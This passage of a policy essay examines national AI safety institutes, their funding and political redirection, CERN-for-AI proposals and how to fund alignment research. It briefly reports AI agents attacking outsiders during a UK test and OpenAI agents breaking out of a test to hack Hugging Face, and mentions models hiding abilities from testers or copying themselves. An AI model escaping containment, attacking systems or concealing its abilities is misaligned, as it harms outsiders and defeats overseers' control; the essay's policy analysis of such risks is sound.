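The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. It also tests models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

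The White House has since become much more directly involved. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the center would probably keep testing models but might not be free to publish the results. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the most advanced models, though the White House called the arrangement voluntary.

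The center still publishes findings. In July, the center and the British institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model trailed the leading American ones at cyberattacks. The White House welcomed that result, so a finding that embarrassed an American company or the administration would be a better test of the center's independence.

The European Union's AI Office belongs to the same Commission department that ran the flagship competition, but it has a much firmer legal basis. The EU's AI Act sets most of its tasks and lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. It also provides for a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI companies and can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. Britain has nothing similar. But an office with many legal duties has less room to follow an unexpected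 research question.

Canada's institute is smaller and has two parts that choose research differently. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on the government's priorities. CIFAR, an independent research charity, runs a programme in which scientists propose their own projects. This protects some long-term research from urgent requests, though the government still decides how much money each part gets.

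The national institutes also meet in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and have run joint exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common evaluation practices. The network can help its members measure the same things, but it cannot tell them what to study because, unlike CERN's Council, it does not control a shared research budget.

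### Ministers or an independent board

An institute inside a ministry can get its findings to decision-makers quickly. In his first few days, Irving checked the technical wording of safety commitments that companies were about to make at a summit in Seoul. The staff can also work with the intelligence agencies on matters they could not discuss with a university. If the institute does something reckless, Parliament can question the minister responsible.

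The same closeness makes the institute easy to redirect. Burnham moved it within days of taking office, without a new law. The American center's troubles over publication suggest how a less sympathetic government might treat inconvenient results. A body with its own legal status and board would be harder to silence, and companies and foreign governments might trust it more. It might also be slower, and ministers could stop listening to it.

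Independence from ministers would not be enough on its own, since the Human Brain Project's directors already had it in abundance. The case for ministerial control is strong for urgent tests, because the government needs the results and has to act on them. It is much weaker for alignment research and grants, where ministers have no special knowledge and a few weeks' delay rarely matters. A committee of outside scientists could review that part of the work and publish its advice, while the institute stayed in the Cabinet Office. Ministers could keep the power to withhold results for security reasons, provided someone independent of them could check those reasons.

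## How have elections and budgets changed AI safety institutes?

Britain and the United States each changed governing party within 15 months of founding an AI safety institute. Both new governments kept their institute but removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The British institute stopped studying bias, kept its alignment research and has since received a large increase in funding. The American institute still tests models for security risks, but it must now also help American companies compete.

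Ministers have found the institutes easy to redirect because there is no treaty, large machine or regional workforce to prevent it. But the institutes are cheap, so a new government would save little by closing them.

### The British taskforce of 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and ministers wanted experts of their own. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government said it would keep funding the institute every year until 2030 if the institute still needed the money. The funding was subject to spending reviews, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years.

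This promise was not written into law, so the next government could have dropped it. Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the planned law would also make the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. Two years later, Parliament has not passed such a law.

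### Safety becomes security

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The timing made the change look like a concession to Washington, but Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and matched what the public expected of such a body.

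The letter also changed the institute's research. Kyle ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, which he said other programmes in the department were dealing with. The institute therefore lost a subject it had worked on only a year before, when it published a test of bias in models' career advice. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

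Alignment remained part of the institute's work. Near the end of the letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a minister said one of the institute's priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control, according to the text reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In June, another minister told Parliament that the government was supporting the institute's alignment work "in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

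There was money behind these statements too. The institute launched the Alignment Project after it had dropped "safety" from its name.

The overall change is hard to describe as simply a broadening or a narrowing. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), attributes the new name to a "broader mandate". That description fits the work on crime but not the work on bias.

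Critics were more worried about the quality of the testing. The AI Now Institute feared that superficial checks done in the name of security would give companies' models "a clean chit" before they were ready for military use. The British institute's published results don't support this fear so far, since several have been unflattering to the companies. But they include little about military systems, which an institute would be least likely to discuss in public.

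### Burnham's reorganisation and the extra £120 million

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, a fellow Labour politician, as prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) contrasts Starmer's hopes for growth through AI with Burnham's focus on the cost of living, regional government and social care. In his first week, Burnham scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme and broke up the technology department, but the institute only moved to the Cabinet Office.

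The move still created uncertainty about money. On 22 July, Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) reported that members had used an urgent question to press the government about its plans and funding for AI and science. The government clarified the institute's funding on 24 October, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it. That is more than the taskforce's whole starting budget and about a fifth of the full £600 million package.

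The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers. The figure is probably a total, because the same announcement gives another item, research on how AI will affect jobs, as £10 million "per year". Reuters lists £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same item, the Treasury was counting a little over two years of spending, which would fit a period ending in March 2029, when departments' current day-to-day budgets run out. Over that period, the institute would receive about £50 million extra a year. If the money has to last until March 2030, when the current capital budgets end, the institute would receive about £35 million extra a year.

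It is also unclear how much of this will pay for alignment research. The Treasury's description mentions testing new systems, developing technical standards and understanding risks. Alignment could count as understanding risks, but the institute had already said it was unlikely to repeat the Alignment Project's grants in 2026. Testing may therefore grow more than the slower work of alignment research, even though ministers have promised to support both.

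Recent accidents probably helped the institute get the money. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. One happened in July during the institute's own test, when AI agents attacked outsiders. A particle physics laboratory that lost control of its equipment might expect a smaller budget, but this institute studies dangerous AI, so even its own mistake showed why the government needed the research.

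### The letter of 29 November

A month after the budget, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had a chance to influence policy more directly when they sent Prime Minister Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November. He read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day and then published it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript.

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They did not know whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also said that current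 safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

This is the problem that alignment research is meant to solve, so the institute clearly still cared about it after 2025. It probably wasn't just trying to alarm ministers, although public bodies usually benefit when ministers are alarmed. The institute already had its £120 million, and directors who only wanted to alarm people would probably not have included so many warnings about their own uncertainty.

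Burnham responded with four principles for international talks. One is that independent experts should check how well developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. In Britain, the institute is an obvious candidate for this work, which would be a much bigger job than its current one. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, also credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset". Governments rarely praise their opponents' projects, so this is a good sign that the institute has support in both main parties.

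### A new purpose in Washington

The American institute had a weaker start. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, two days after a presidential order on AI, and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with a budget of about $10 million. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the institute a basis in law, but Congress ended its term without passing the bill.

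President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute continued because it belonged to the Commerce Department, but its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks. In March NIST changed its agreement with the institute's outside partners. NIST removed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the list of skills it wanted, and asked partners to work on reducing "ideological bias".

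In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said earlier officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The center's new tasks included comparing American AI with foreign rivals, looking for foreign influence in models from abroad, and defending American companies against what the administration considered unnecessary foreign regulation.

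These tasks changed the center's purpose more than Kyle's letter had changed the British institute's. A body that promotes an industry abroad has less reason to publish bad news about it. But much of the technical work survived. The center kept its voluntary agreements with companies and went on testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick's department called these "demonstrable risks", a term that less clearly covers the dangers alignment research addresses, since many of them have not happened yet.

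None of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

### Five-year money in Canada

Canada gave its institute more certainty by setting aside C$50 million over five years in its April 2024 budget. The institute opened that November. It continued after Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025 and won an election the following month, and it later helped to fund Britain's Alignment Project.

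This was an easier test than the American one, because Carney and Trudeau both belong to the Liberal Party. The amount is also small, averaging C$10 million a year. A fixed budget lets managers offer researchers longer contracts, but it won't grow by itself if testing becomes more expensive.

Other governments have made longer commitments to AI research in general. Singapore has promised over S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030, though this is not its safety institute's budget. The country's digital ministry told Parliament that the money should sustain long-term investments and also respond to "evolving needs" (MDDI, 2026). Those aims can conflict, because the ministry can't promise a laboratory money that it is keeping free for new needs.

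In Australia, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, argued for up to A$100 million a year and called the sum "a rounding error" in a A$735 billion budget. At most, it would be about 0.014 per cent of the budget. This is a good argument that the government could afford it, though small sums are also easy to cut when few voters would notice.

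### Cheap to keep and easy to redirect

Large science projects have some protections that AI safety institutes lack. CERN has a treaty, and the American space station supported jobs in many states. A partly built tunnel also gives politicians a visible reason to continue a project, although the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled despite having one.

The British institute has about 200 staff, mostly in London. The October package also funded regional projects, including a chip design centre in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester, and gave regional mayors £30 million. Local politicians will defend this spending if a later government wants savings. The institute has no similar group of defenders, but prominent researchers and the current prime minister support it.

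So far neither the British nor the American institute has closed, but this is weak evidence that they are secure, because each has been through only one change of governing party. If every such change carried a 30 per cent risk of closure, both institutes would still survive about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Both changes also came while AI was improving quickly and attracting much attention. Nobody knows how the institutes would do in a recession, or after several quiet years in which the risks seemed exaggerated.

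Because AI safety institutes cost little, they are probably less likely than a very expensive megaproject to lose a dramatic vote in a legislature. Opponents could present the Super Collider as a serious part of the budget deficit, while closing the American center would save almost nothing.

An AI safety institute is much more likely than a megaproject to have its work changed without a vote. A minister cannot redirect a particle accelerator to crime research, but Kyle created a criminal misuse team and removed a research subject without a new law. An institute can also decline without anyone deciding to close it. CERN keeps its tunnel through a bad budget year, but good researchers who think their subject will be cut next can take better-paid jobs elsewhere, and a later increase in funding may not bring them back.

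This flexibility has the advantage of letting the British government respond to growing cyber risks without waiting for Parliament. It also let the government drop bias from the institute's work. Whether these were good choices depends on how well other bodies now handle bias. Kyle promised in his letter that they would handle it, but he could not guarantee it.

### What a law could fix

Many British politicians now want a law on AI safety, but they want it to do different things. Kyle's 2024 plan was partly about the institute's independence, while most proposals since then have been about power over companies.

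The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a release. In September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked the AI minister whether voluntary promises were still enough after OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

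The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) goes further and calls for a single AI regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute itself to become an independent regulator for the most advanced models. Its proposal put the new regulator under the technology department, which no longer exists.

Making the institute a regulator could damage its research. In June the minister told Parliament that the institute has early access to models because developers respect it. Engineers might be less willing to discuss a problem they only half understand with someone who could fine their employer. But voluntary access failed once, when in September the White House asked companies to keep new models from the institute. A legal power might not have helped much then. The committee notes that most of the leading developers are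 in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, so Britain's main threat would be to keep a model off the British market.

Timing is another difficulty. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that safety standards and the science of AI risks are still young, and that people disagree about whether a new regulator should wait. Detailed rules could go out of date. A law written in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot, might have required long tests of chatbots' answers. By 2026 the more urgent problem was AI agents that act on computer networks by themselves.

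Parliament can protect an institute while leaving it free to choose its experiments and methods. A short law could require the government to maintain the institute and let it publish its findings, except where publication would be dangerous. The law could also require the institute to study both misuse and loss of control, so ministers who wanted to drop alignment research would have to ask Parliament first. A separate regulator could handle fines and bans, using the institute's results as evidence.

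The government already accepts that a public AI laboratory can work at some distance from ministers. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which got £100 million in the October package, will be an independent non-profit organisation. The lab will rely partly on support that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised, so it may be less independent of companies than of ministers.

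A law would do less for the institute's budget. Congress cut the US BRAIN Initiative's regular budget in the same year that the money scheduled for it by law peaked. Something similar could happen in Britain if the Treasury used the extra £120 million as a reason to cut the institute's regular funding. The simplest safeguard would be to publish the regular budget and the extra money separately each year, so that MPs could see whether one was replacing the other.

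## Should public alignment research be concentrated in one institution?

Governments should probably concentrate some of the resources alignment researchers use in one institution, but not the decisions about which ideas to pursue. Large computers, secure buildings and access to unreleased models are expensive or hard to arrange, and many teams can share them. But a single management that backed only a few approaches could easily miss the right one.

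People who want a "CERN for AI" often have something much larger than alignment research in mind. More than a dozen proposals have used the label. Some are for a public laboratory that would study the safety of companies' models. Others are for a European competitor to the American companies, or for a global project that would build the most advanced AI itself. Either of these last two would probably spend most of its money making AI more capable.

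### A European laboratory with many directors

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published the most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, in early 2025. The plan proposes a public laboratory to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. Its design borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency that gave individual programme managers unusual freedom.

Each programme director would take on one hard problem. Directors would spend three months refining a proposal and defending it before the laboratory's leaders and outside experts. Successful directors would then have five to seven years to pursue their proposals. They could award grants, set challenges and choose their own partners.

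Some programmes would pay researchers at universities and companies across Europe. Others would use full-time teams inside the laboratory, because the work is sensitive or needs the same people to collaborate closely for years. The leaders would assign each programme to a lower or upper security tier. For example, a new method for finding software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders, so it would probably stay on a secure site with very few outside collaborators.

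Representatives of the member governments would sit on the main board, set strategy and leave daily decisions to the managers. Companies could give advice but not vote. Two boards of independent experts would report to the main board, one on whether the work still served the laboratory's mission and the other on how the laboratory scaled up and released its models. The laboratory would write rules in advance for tightening security and oversight as its models became more capable. It would publish its early models openly, license riskier ones to vetted companies and keep the most dangerous on its own computers.

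This plan avoids the Human Brain Project's worst mistake because it does not depend on one founder's theory. The think tank expects most programmes to fail and says success in about 10 per cent should be enough. A director can also back an idea that most of the field dislikes, which a committee would rarely do. But the same leaders would choose the directors, approve their plans and sort them into tiers. If those leaders misunderstood the problem in the same way, having many directors might not help much.

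The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. It would reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff spending for foundational research, such as understanding what happens inside models, because the Centre for Future Generations fears that quick applications would otherwise crowd this work out. A quarter of the whole budget would be roughly €8 billion, more than 200 times the size of Britain's Alignment Project. However, the think tank's definition of foundational research includes making models reason more reliably, which would also make them more capable, so it is hard to say how much alignment research the money would buy.

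Most of the cost comes from trying to build leading models. Reddel and Pataki's earlier article, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, called for about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips at no more than five sites, so that Europe could compete with the top companies by 2026. AI chips last about four years on average, so much of this cost would soon recur. A laboratory that mainly studied other people's models could be far smaller.

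The think tank wants to set up the laboratory as a joint undertaking, a legal form for partnerships between the EU, governments and companies. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, used this form and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. The blueprint attributes this to unclear management and restrictive hiring rules, and proposes that the new laboratory be free to pay competitive salaries.

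### Miles Brundage's international project

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes a more ambitious version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He would like companies and countries to gradually merge their most advanced AI work into one civilian project, with the United States involved from the start and, he hopes, China before long.

The members would first design secure chips and data centres so that nobody could steal the project's models. Next they would pool their safety research and agree on how much risk to accept. They would combine their computers and engineers to build AI well beyond human abilities only after these steps. Finally, they would share it with the world, often in weaker versions.

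Most of what matters for alignment is in the shared safety research stage. Companies would test one another's models, because some of the best experts on any model work for a competitor. Outside scientists could study the internal workings of the most advanced models on site or through special software, without receiving copies that might leak. The project would also use AI systems to do safety research and look for faults in other AI systems.

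Brundage argues that the best safety or security engineer can currently help only one company, which may not have the most capable model. He also thinks a single project with a large lead could slow down when safety required it. Companies in a close race cannot easily do that, since a competitor may overtake them. He also argues on moral grounds that because advanced AI exposes everyone to risk, everyone should share in its benefits and have some say over it.

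He admits that the idea needs much more work, and calls the lack of a detailed plan the biggest obstacle to support. He leaves open how members would sell what they invented, and is unsure what to do about military uses. He answers "It could be!" to the question of whether the project would become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. Before anyone starts the project, he wants people to discuss how to wind it down.

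His way of starting is more practical than the rest of the plan, and it wouldn't require anyone to take a large risk all at once. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also make promises that take effect only when enough others have joined.

The best argument for a merger is the chance to slow down, which no programme of research grants can offer. But slowing down depends on nearly all the leading developers joining. A project with a few governments and one or two companies might add another competitor to the race. Brundage replies that even a small group could do a lot for security and safety. That is probably true, but its members could share security designs and test one another's models without merging.

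A merger would also make a mistake in alignment harder to notice. The members would have to choose one or a few systems to scale up. If they chose a method with a hidden flaw, there might be no independent laboratory with equally capable models to find it. Brundage wants to spread power over the project by requiring more approvals for the biggest decisions and letting randomly chosen people make some of them. Both ideas are sensible, but votes would protect the public only if the people controlling the computers obeyed them.

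### Small collaborations, or a treaty first

Some alignment researchers would prefer big science to grow out of small collaborations. A mathematician, an engineer who trains models and someone who writes safety rules might start with one narrow problem, such as what evidence would show that a model could not hide its abilities from its testers. As more such groups formed, they could share tools and eventually jointly ask governments for larger facilities. Supporters of this approach worry that a government or company setting the goal from above would choose it too early and too narrowly.

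This is how particle physicists came to share accelerators, and it suits a field that does not yet agree on its basic questions. But it may be slow. Academics advance by publishing in their own subjects, and somebody would have to pay for shared tools long before the groups were large enough to ask for them.

Other people who fear a catastrophe consider the idea a distraction. They want countries to agree on limits for AI developers, then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In their view, the versions of a CERN for AI that governments might build would mostly be new laboratories trying to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. They think a large benefit would require a pause and a merger of those companies, which governments are unlikely to manage.

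Their criticism is a good argument against another catch-up laboratory but a weaker one against alignment research, because some treaties would depend on that research. A treaty could ban models above a certain size without new science. But if it allowed only models that people could reliably control, inspectors would need a test for that, and nobody has one yet. Governments can fund research while they negotiate, although ministers have limited attention and a new laboratory is easier to announce than a treaty.

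### What the EU has launched

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI in July 2024 while seeking a second term. The Commission plans to deliver it through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, according to Science|Business's *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE links existing institutions across Europe instead of building a new laboratory. Its core is €107 million of research grants, about 0.3 per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted. Universitat de Lleida's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* reports that €75 million of the pilot money is for research networks and doctoral training.

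RAISE began in November 2025 and was still a pilot the following August (ERA Portal Austria, *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon*, 2026). About seven months after the launch, the Commission started recruiting scientists for a board to help steer RAISE. In October the Commission opened an online hub where researchers can look for data, computing power and expertise (EGI, *RAISE Hub*, 2026). Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others promised support, which can include models, computing and software (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026).

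RAISE covers both the use of AI in science and research on AI itself, but the Commission talks mostly about helping biologists, climate scientists and scholars in the humanities. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* warns that without focus RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once". The think tank would prefer a central hub for foundational research and a network of programmes across Europe. The criticism seems fair if RAISE is meant to be a CERN for AI, but a network makes more sense if the aim is to help scientists use AI.

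A newer project looks more like the original proposal. On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year on public computers. The laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

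A hundred million hours equals about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year. Reddel and Pataki wanted 200,000 superchips, each with two such chips, so the new laboratory would have roughly 3 per cent as many chips as they proposed. That could still be very useful for alignment research but is unlikely to be enough to overtake the leading companies.

The laboratory's announced aims are to keep talented people in Europe, make breakthroughs through open science and encourage new companies. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described what appears to be an earlier version of the same project. Its possible priorities included AI agents and robots, research that would mostly make AI more capable. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* supported that version as a way to develop more reliable models,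 so the laboratory may also do alignment research. Private partners are providing up to four-fifths of the starting money, and they may benefit from particular kinds of research, as a chipmaker does from research that needs a lot of chips. It is therefore important to know who will choose the research.

*Next Frontier AI Launches at EurIPS in Copenhagen* (2026) describes a plan by SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, for three new European laboratories. SPRIND is choosing the teams through an open competition. It will control the money, but separate teams can try different ideas. SPRIND wants the laboratories to compete with the world's leading AI developers, so this is not mainly an alignment programme either.

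### Evidence on team size, grant size and patience

The best-known study of large and small teams supports keeping many small ones. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They asked whether each one developed existing ideas or disrupted them, meaning that later researchers turned to it instead of the older work it built on.

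To measure this, they looked at what later papers cited. If *A* later papers cite a paper but none of its references, *B* cite both, and *C* cite only the references, its disruption score is (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B* + *C*). The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper with *A* = 6, *B* = 2 and *C* = 2 scores 0.4.

As teams grew from one person to 50, disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. The same scientists also tended to produce less disruptive work when they joined larger teams, so the difference did not arise only because more original people work alone. But good research can score low. A paper on creating a Bose-Einstein condensate, an unusual state of extremely cold matter, scored −0.58, and the scientist who led the work shared a Nobel Prize for it.

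Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli later found a serious problem with the measure. Papers' reference lists have grown longer, and the longer a paper's list, the more likely a later author is to cite something on it. This lowers the paper's score even if its ideas are just as original. When the three researchers adjusted for this and other factors, the effect of team size was very small, and among teams of eight or more, larger teams were slightly more disruptive. The original result is therefore weak evidence that a large team will have less original ideas.

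We also can't infer much about the size of an institution from evidence about team size, because a laboratory with 2,000 staff can contain 300 small teams. In 2017 six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. Five years later, a team of 20 at OpenAI made the method work at scale, using it to train language models to follow instructions. Well-funded companies supported both teams.

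Evidence on grant size bears more directly on how to divide a budget. In 2013 Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie studied Canadian university researchers in three fields of biology and chemistry. They compared each person's grants from the national science council with four measures of impact over four years: papers published, total citations, citations to the most-cited paper and the number of highly cited papers. Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact, and each extra dollar generally added less. Those whose funding increased did not reliably do better afterwards.

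These were mostly grants to ordinary university laboratories, often for tens of thousands of dollars a year, so they can't show what happens when a team needs millions of pounds to run an experiment at all. They do suggest that a funder shouldn't assume a grant five times as large will produce five times as much, especially for theoretical work, where the main cost is salaries.

The duration of funding may matter as much as the amount. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with 393 similarly accomplished scientists who mostly relied on government grants. The charity funded people instead of projects, for five years at a time. Its first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who lost their place got money to wind down. Government grants were usually shorter and tied to a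 specific project.

After allowing for scientists' earlier careers, the study estimated that the charity's support increased the number of papers they published by 39 per cent and the number in the top 1 per cent for citations by 96 per cent. The scientists it supported also published more papers that did worse than their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. But they also received more money and prestige, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from the charity's patience.

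The charity was one large, well-funded institution, and its scientists still chose their own research. The Centre for Future Generations' plan for five- to seven-year programmes has a similar advantage. But AI changes so quickly that a team could spend much of that time studying a kind of model that companies no longer build. A director should be able to change the team's research question without reapplying for funding.

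### Twenty small bets or four large ones

Suppose a government spends £100 million on alignment research by funding twenty approaches at £5 million each. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

If it put £25 million into each of four approaches instead, each would need about a 23 per cent chance of success to match the 64 per cent chance overall, or roughly four and a half times the chance for five times the money. If returns diminished as they did in the Canadian study, large projects might fall well short of 23 per cent. For example, if the chance of success grew with the square root of the money, each £25 million project would have an 11 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one of the four succeeded would be only 38 per cent.

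These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic. Suppose all twenty approaches try to read a model's intentions from its internal activity, and there is a 50 per cent chance that this is impossible. If it is possible, each approach has a 10 per cent chance of success, so each approach's overall chance is still 5 per cent. But the chance of at least one success falls to 44 per cent, and funding forty approaches instead of twenty would only raise it to 49 per cent.

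If the government divided the twenty approaches evenly among five unrelated assumptions, each with the same 50 per cent chance of being right, the chance of at least one success would rise to 61 per cent without extra money. Four large projects with different assumptions could match twenty small ones that shared one assumption, even if each large project had only a 13 or 14 per cent chance of success. Funders should therefore care more about how the proposals differ than about how many there are.

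Small grants are also wasteful if they provide less than the minimum an approach needs. To find out whether a new training method stops models from cheating, a team might have to train a large model several times, at a cost of perhaps £20 million. A £5 million version might use a model too small for the cheating to appear. If that reduced each small project's chance of success to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed would be only 18 per cent. With four properly funded projects, each with a 15 per cent chance, it would be 48 per cent.

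A shared facility offers a way around this. Suppose the government spent £40 million on computers and access to models, and the other £60 million on twelve teams at £5 million each. If the facility did not help the teams, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 46 per cent. To get back to 64 per cent, the facility would have to raise each team's chance of success from 5 to about 8 per cent. That seems plausible for teams that train large models but unlikely for teams of mathematicians.

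The example assumes that everyone will recognise a success, which is doubtful in alignment research. Suppose each approach that fails has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work. With twenty approaches, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one failure will look like a success. More approaches make both real and false successes more likely, so a government that funds many of them also needs demanding tests run by people who did not invent the methods.

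The government could also spend the money in stages. It could give £2 million to each of twenty pilots and keep £60 million for the most promising, much as the BRAIN Initiative did with its team grants. This works best when early results help predict later ones. If the best approach only works on very large models, it could fail in a small pilot and be eliminated.

### What alignment researchers need to share

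Computing power is the easiest thing to share, because researchers can compete for time on the same machines without agreeing on a theory. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that chips and servers can be added unit by unit, so an AI centre could expand much faster than a particle accelerator. A government could start with a modest centre and enlarge it if it lacked computing time for good proposals.

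Researchers disagree about how much access they need to the newest models. Chatham House thinks research on models' internal workings may not require the latest models. Brundage worries that outsiders can do this research only on freely available models, which are somewhat behind. Both may be right at different stages, since a team can develop a method on an older model but has to test it on a newer one to know whether it works there.

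One public institution might get better access to companies' AI models than many universities could. It could bargain with several companies at once, compare their models and check visiting researchers' security. But companies may fear that outsiders will copy a model or reveal how it works. Without a law requiring access, the institution would depend on the companies' goodwill, as Britain's institute does.

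A public laboratory could avoid some of this dependence by training its own models, even if they were not the best in the world. If researchers could see all the training data, change any step and retrain the model, they could run experiments that companies rarely allow outsiders to run. The European Future AI Initiative could provide this access, since it plans to work openly and will have enough computing power to train models of a useful size. Researchers would still need to repeat the most important experiments on companies' models.

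Security matters most in a few areas, such as testing whether a model can break into computer networks or copy itself elsewhere. These tests need isolated computers and trained staff, and it would be wasteful for every university to have its own. Most theoretical work does not need this protection. If a laboratory put all its alignment research under the same security restrictions, outside scientists would find it harder to spot mistakes, and foreign researchers might not be able to join.

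Putting the best safety researchers in one public building has other disadvantages. Chatham House warns that they might lose touch with what companies are doing, and that large technology companies might come to dominate the institution anyway. It also points out that AI safety involves values and social effects as well as technical faults, and that some harms appear only after people start using a product. A central laboratory would be a poor place to study many of these problems.

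Several independent funders are probably better than one for ideas about alignment itself. Suppose a committee rejects a strange but good proposal 70 per cent of the time. With three independent committees, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 66 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single committee. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because the same experts would probably advise all three. Funders could recruit some reviewers from other subjects, or let each committee member approve one small grant that the others oppose.

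## Where does the comparison with megaprojects break down?

The lessons of CERN and the Human Genome Project are less reliable where AI differs from physics and biology. AI models change faster than a large project can be built, and private companies own the best ones. Researchers cannot publish everything they find, and they have no agreed test for success. These differences weaken the case for long fixed plans and fully open data but strengthen the case for funding in stages and independent reviewers.

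Another problem is that most of the evidence comes from a handful of famous projects, chosen after their outcomes were known.

### AI moves faster than a ten-year plan

The physicists who proposed the Large Hadron Collider's detectors in the early 1990s were still looking for the same particle when the machine started up in 2008. AI researchers can't expect their questions to last that long. In a report from the testing organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of software tasks AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

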